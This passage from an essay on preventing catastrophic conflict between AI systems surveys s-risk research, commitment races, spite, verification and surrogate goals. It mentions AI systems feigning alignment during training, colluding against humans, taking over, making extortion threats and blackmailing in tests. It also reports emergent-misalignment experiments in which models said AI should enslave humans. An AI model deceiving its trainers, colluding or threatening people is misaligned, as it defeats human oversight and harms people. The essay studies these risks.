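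An AI that consulted its overseers before doing anything irreversible would avoid many such mistakes. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes three ways intent alignment might still not be enough. Developers might have built the AI so that it cannot make its promises believable or reveal its secrets safely. The AI might have unintentionally distorted what its overseers want, for instance through the advice it gave them. Or a catastrophe might have left the overseers unable to correct the AI's misunderstandings.

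In 2021 the Center listed five causes of conflict and thought four of them could lead to catastrophe even between AI systems aligned with their overseers. Only the fifth, a lack of interest in agreement or a wish to do harm, could itself be a failure of alignment. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk* argues that people's intentions conflict, and that AI systems would act on them too quickly for any human process to settle the disputes. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky seems to think the subject isn't worth the distraction from the real problem, but that many people in AI safety organisations see danger in several different scenarios.

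Work on reducing conflict might help even if alignment fails. Developers might not know whether an AI will end up caring about profit, praise or high scores, but they can still predict that keeping only the agents that outscore their rivals will favour spite. Changing this selection rule might make an AI less hostile even if it doesn't give the AI the right goals. The change would have to take effect before the AI understands training well enough to behave as its developers want while keeping other goals.

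Reducing conflict among AIs offers less to people who prioritize preventing extinction. If a misaligned AI has already killed everyone, peace between it and its rivals might prevent the torment of digital minds, but it would come too late to save humanity. Making an AI less prone to conflict would help prevent extinction only if it also made the AI more willing to strike a deal with people while they were still alive.

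The Center gives two reasons why preventing catastrophic conflict might not be easier than preventing it and also getting everything else we want from AI, even though it sounds easier. The quickest way to prevent conflict might be to work on alignment or cooperation in general, and influencing a misaligned AI might be harder than preventing the misalignment. Clifton and co-authors expect most remaining disagreements to be about numbers, such as how likely each kind of conflict is and how much each measure would help. Their conditions show that conflict work could make a difference, but not that it would do more good than alignment work.

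### Leaving the problem to aligned AI

If developers build an intent-aligned AI that is better at game theory than any human, they could ask it how AI systems should bargain, and it might make more progress in a month than people have made since 2020. On this view, we should concentrate on aligning that AI and leave research on bargaining to it. The Center agrees that people with such assistants would be much better placed than we are to improve cooperation.

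The main objection is that some irreversible decisions may come before such help is available. In an example from DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but there is a delay before either can see what the other has done. Both might lock in the demand before discovering that the two are incompatible, and an assistant that arrived afterwards could not undo it. A commitment to back down if the other side has made an incompatible demand could prevent this, but each system might decide not to make one for fear that a rival who knew about it would demand more.

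The Center gives other reasons to start early. Alignment might fail before we have any assistants we can trust. Competition might push developers to build a highly capable system without first building more limited systems to help them. Even if the first systems are aligned, they will have to bargain over the design of their successors, possibly with little time to think.

It may also be hard to hand this research over to AI. DiGiovanni notes that people often cannot check conceptual arguments quickly, so they may not know which of an AI's answers to trust. Better reasoning may not correct every mistake either. DiGiovanni cites work suggesting that attitudes to decision theory do not correct themselves, since an agent may judge a proposed change by the theory it already holds. The attitudes of early AI systems, or of the people who train them, could therefore affect how hard later systems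 try to avoid conflict.

Leaving most of the theory to AI seems sensible, because a wrong answer today would do little harm if an AI corrected it later, but it seems much less sensible to leave decisions about what to reward in training and when an AI may make irrevocable commitments. Developers do not need a complete theory of bargaining to forbid an AI from binding its successors without permission.

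### How the main measures affect each risk

Nobody has measured how much any of these measures would reduce either risk. The table shows the direction in which the arguments point.

| Measure | Extinction risk | S-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Removing spite from training | Lower, because more deals are better than war | Lower, because spite is a motive for cruelty |
| Limiting when an AI may commit itself | Lower, unless rivals exploit its caution | Lower, especially if it cannot make irrevocable threats |
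| Better verification | Lower between rivals, but higher if AI systems use it to cooperate against people | Uncertain, because both promises and threats become more believable |
| Shared bargaining standards among developers | Lower if the main developers join | Lower if the main developers join |
| An agreement between states to halt development | Lower while it holds | Lower while it holds |
| Surrogate goals | Little change | Lower, except against spiteful threateners |

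Removing spite has more experimental work behind it than most of the others. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises experiments in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans. Some models gave such misaligned answers up to half the time. In a related experiment, training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture led to misaligned answers 15.9% of the time. Filtering out vengeful examples may therefore not be enough, because malice can also develop from training data without them.

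One partial remedy is inoculation prompting. In one demonstration, researchers trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with an instruction telling it that it always spoke Spanish. When they removed the instruction, the model answered in English but still used capitals. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training did less to make it a general habit. Researchers can apply the same method to malice by asking for it during training and removing the request afterwards. Later work found that prompts resembling the original instruction can still bring the unwanted trait back.

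These experiments concern what models say in conversation, so they are only indirect evidence about how a powerful AI would bargain. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes a more direct test of whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful in general, but the Center had not yet published the results.

Limiting commitments could reduce conflict even if only one side did it. In the earlier game of Chicken over a territory, A gets 60 if both sides stay flexible and 52 if only B commits. If A's developers forbade it to make hasty commitments, there would be no war, but A could lose 8. Rivals who knew about the rule would have more reason to commit, and a developer in close competition might abandon the rule. It would do most to reduce s-risks if it also required every threat to be limited and possible to withdraw, because the worst suffering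 is likely to come from punishments that nobody can stop. The Center on Long-Term Risk tentatively named this kind of guidance one of its two most promising technical directions, along with research on the origins of preferences such as spite.

Verification is more likely to backfire, because an AI that can prove it will keep a promise can probably also prove that it will carry out a threat. Verification would still help rivals prove their strength and trust each other's promises, and it could prevent punishments for offences that never happened. In 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm.

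Suppose an AI makes no threats because its targets wouldn't believe them. It then gains a way to prove that it will follow through, and threatens 100 targets. Although 90 give in, it carries out its threats against the other ten, when before it had carried out none. If the same technology prevented a war that would have killed everyone, people who put extinction first would welcome it, but people who put suffering first would want to know how bad the ten executed threats were.

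DiGiovanni therefore wants faster progress on commitments that support cooperation, such as a commitment to cooperate only with agents that have made the same commitment, than on other kinds. It is unclear how far anyone can develop one kind without improving the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that AI systems that are better at cooperating might collude at humans' expense. That could increase extinction risk even if the systems never fought one another.

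Developers could agree on standards for how their AI systems bargain. In Kokotajlo's example of a commitment race, either theory of fairness would have prevented the war if both AI systems had used it. The Center has also proposed "collaborative game specification", in which AI systems agree on a model of their dispute before they bargain. If A thought it had an 80% chance of winning a war and B put its own chance at 60%, they would first settle on one set of odds. But each would have a reason to argue for odds that favoured it, and the Center acknowledges that the method does not prevent incompatible commitments.

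States could instead agree not to build such powerful systems yet. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose halting dangerous advances until development can proceed safely, while keeping access to today's safe applications. This would delay both dangers and give researchers more time to study bargaining. But states could start a war if they enforced an agreement by attacking secret projects, and rivalry would return if the agreement collapsed.

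Surrogate goals are a weaker candidate for a shared priority, because they change what a threatener does after the target refuses. An AI that bombs its rival's power stations to win a war is not carrying out a threat, so the rival's surrogate goal would not protect the people who needed the electricity. Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, and other kinds could do more. DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems could settle a conflict by simulating a war instead of fighting one, which would protect bystanders as well as possible hostages. Proposed historical precedents include single combat between champions and "counting coup", in which warriors of the American Plains won honour by touching an enemy. AI systems would still have to trust the simulation, and the loser would have to accept the result.

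### Where the priorities separate

St Jules pointed out that preventing extinction preserves possible targets for threats, but this objection applies less to work on conflict than to most other work on extinction. A better bargaining method that prevents a war that would have killed everyone may also make threats less common in the years that follow. A bunker that saved a small group of people would not have this second benefit, because it would not change how AI systems bargain.

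Giving all power to one actor would be a more troubling way to reduce conflict. People who put suffering first might prefer a single careful power, because it could stop almost anyone from making threats. But in *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think humanity would be safer with several powers.

However, whoever wins a struggle for total control is unlikely to be a typical person. The EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* says that people with narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits seem more likely than average to reach positions of power, and treats such people as a danger for both existential risk and s-risks. Rivals who expected to lose could also start a war out of fear of a takeover. Concentrating power might therefore end conflict eventually but make it more likely in the meantime, and neither priority gives a general reason to support concentrating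 it.

People focused on preventing extinction and people focused on preventing suffering could also disagree about when to give in to a threat. Suppose a rival threatens to torment a huge number of digital minds unless a state surrenders the weapons that deter a war of extermination. Giving up the weapons might prevent the torment but leave everyone easier to kill, while refusing would keep the deterrent but risk the torment. Better bargaining could make this choice less common, but people who disagreed about which outcome was worse would still disagree about what to do if it arose.

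### Could public discussion make threats more likely?

A detailed account of what altruists fear most could help a threatener decide what to threaten. It could also make strange threats more believable. A target that had never heard of using digital minds as hostages might dismiss such a threat as nonsense, but one that had read about it might give in. AI systems also learn from public text, so a model trained on essays about extortion could learn the methods along with the warnings. Anthropic's researchers think fiction about AI may have contributed to blackmail in their tests in a similar way.

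However, some of the remedies work only if people know about them. A surrogate goal or a policy of refusing threats cannot influence a threatener who has never heard of it, and developers cannot agree on bargaining standards without discussing how bargaining fails. The basic ideas are also already public. Kidnappers understood ransom long before anyone worried about AI, and Schelling published his book on making threats believable in 1960.

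The Center on Long-Term Risk says that much of its research on when and how to intervene against s-risks is still not public. DiGiovanni also plans, for now, to keep a test of AI models' reasoning about safe Pareto improvements inside the organisation. The stated reason is that AI companies could train on the test and improve their models' general reasoning, which is a different concern from teaching people how to make threats.

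Secrecy makes the work harder to judge. A reader of the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda asked for a list of scenarios in which safe Pareto improvements should help. The list would let outsiders check whether the method applies to realistic cases, but very specific scenarios might also give threateners ideas. There seems to be no evidence on how large this danger is. Publishing ways to avoid spite, slow down commitments and protect victims seems reasonable, but there is little to gain from publishing which cruel threats would work best.

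### How organisations rank the work

Even the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group most closely associated with AI conflict, now has more people studying malice than bargaining. Its *2025 Plans* describes conflict as a major risk factor for s-risks, and lists the behaviour of AI models in long interactions with one another as one of three candidates for its main experimental work. The Center instead chose to study how models acquire different characters, or "personas", because it wanted a subject that outsiders could easily understand and that would help it work with leading AI companies. The choice therefore does not show that it considers bargaining less important.

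By late 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk had settled on two programmes, one on personas and one on safe Pareto improvements. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says the personas programme would narrow its focus to malevolent personas, and that a staff shortage was holding back the programme on safe Pareto improvements. Of the eight research fellows who started that June, six worked on personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on broader strategy. The Center wants to understand and prevent traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness.

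Cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together despite differing interests, has attracted more money. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026) lists conflict, collusion and new security weaknesses among the dangers that arise when many AI agents interact. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* says it is not enough to focus on the safety and alignment of individual models. The fund's partners are Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the British research agency ARIA. The fund is 25 times the $400,000 that the Center on Long-Term Risk was trying to raise for 2026, but it covers a much wider field, and there is no guarantee that much of it will go to preventing wars or executed threats.

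The field's stated priorities are equally broad. At the Cooperative AI Foundation's summer school in August 2026, Lewis Hammond recommended work on testing many agents together, on collusion, and on the inequality that could arise if some people have better agents than others. He also told researchers to consider whether their work could backfire or help people do harm, according to the foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026). Oesterheld spoke about interventions such as safe Pareto improvements. The foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* (2026) warns that current rules and risk management are not equipped for the dangers that arise when agents from different organisations interact.

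Organisations that put extinction first tend to address conflict indirectly. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cite geopolitical instability as one reason for a halt, but their proposal would prevent the most dangerous systems from being built rather than teach them to bargain. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) covers safeguards against people using AI to seize power and describes planned research on when people could make deals with AI systems to reduce the risk of a misaligned AI taking over.
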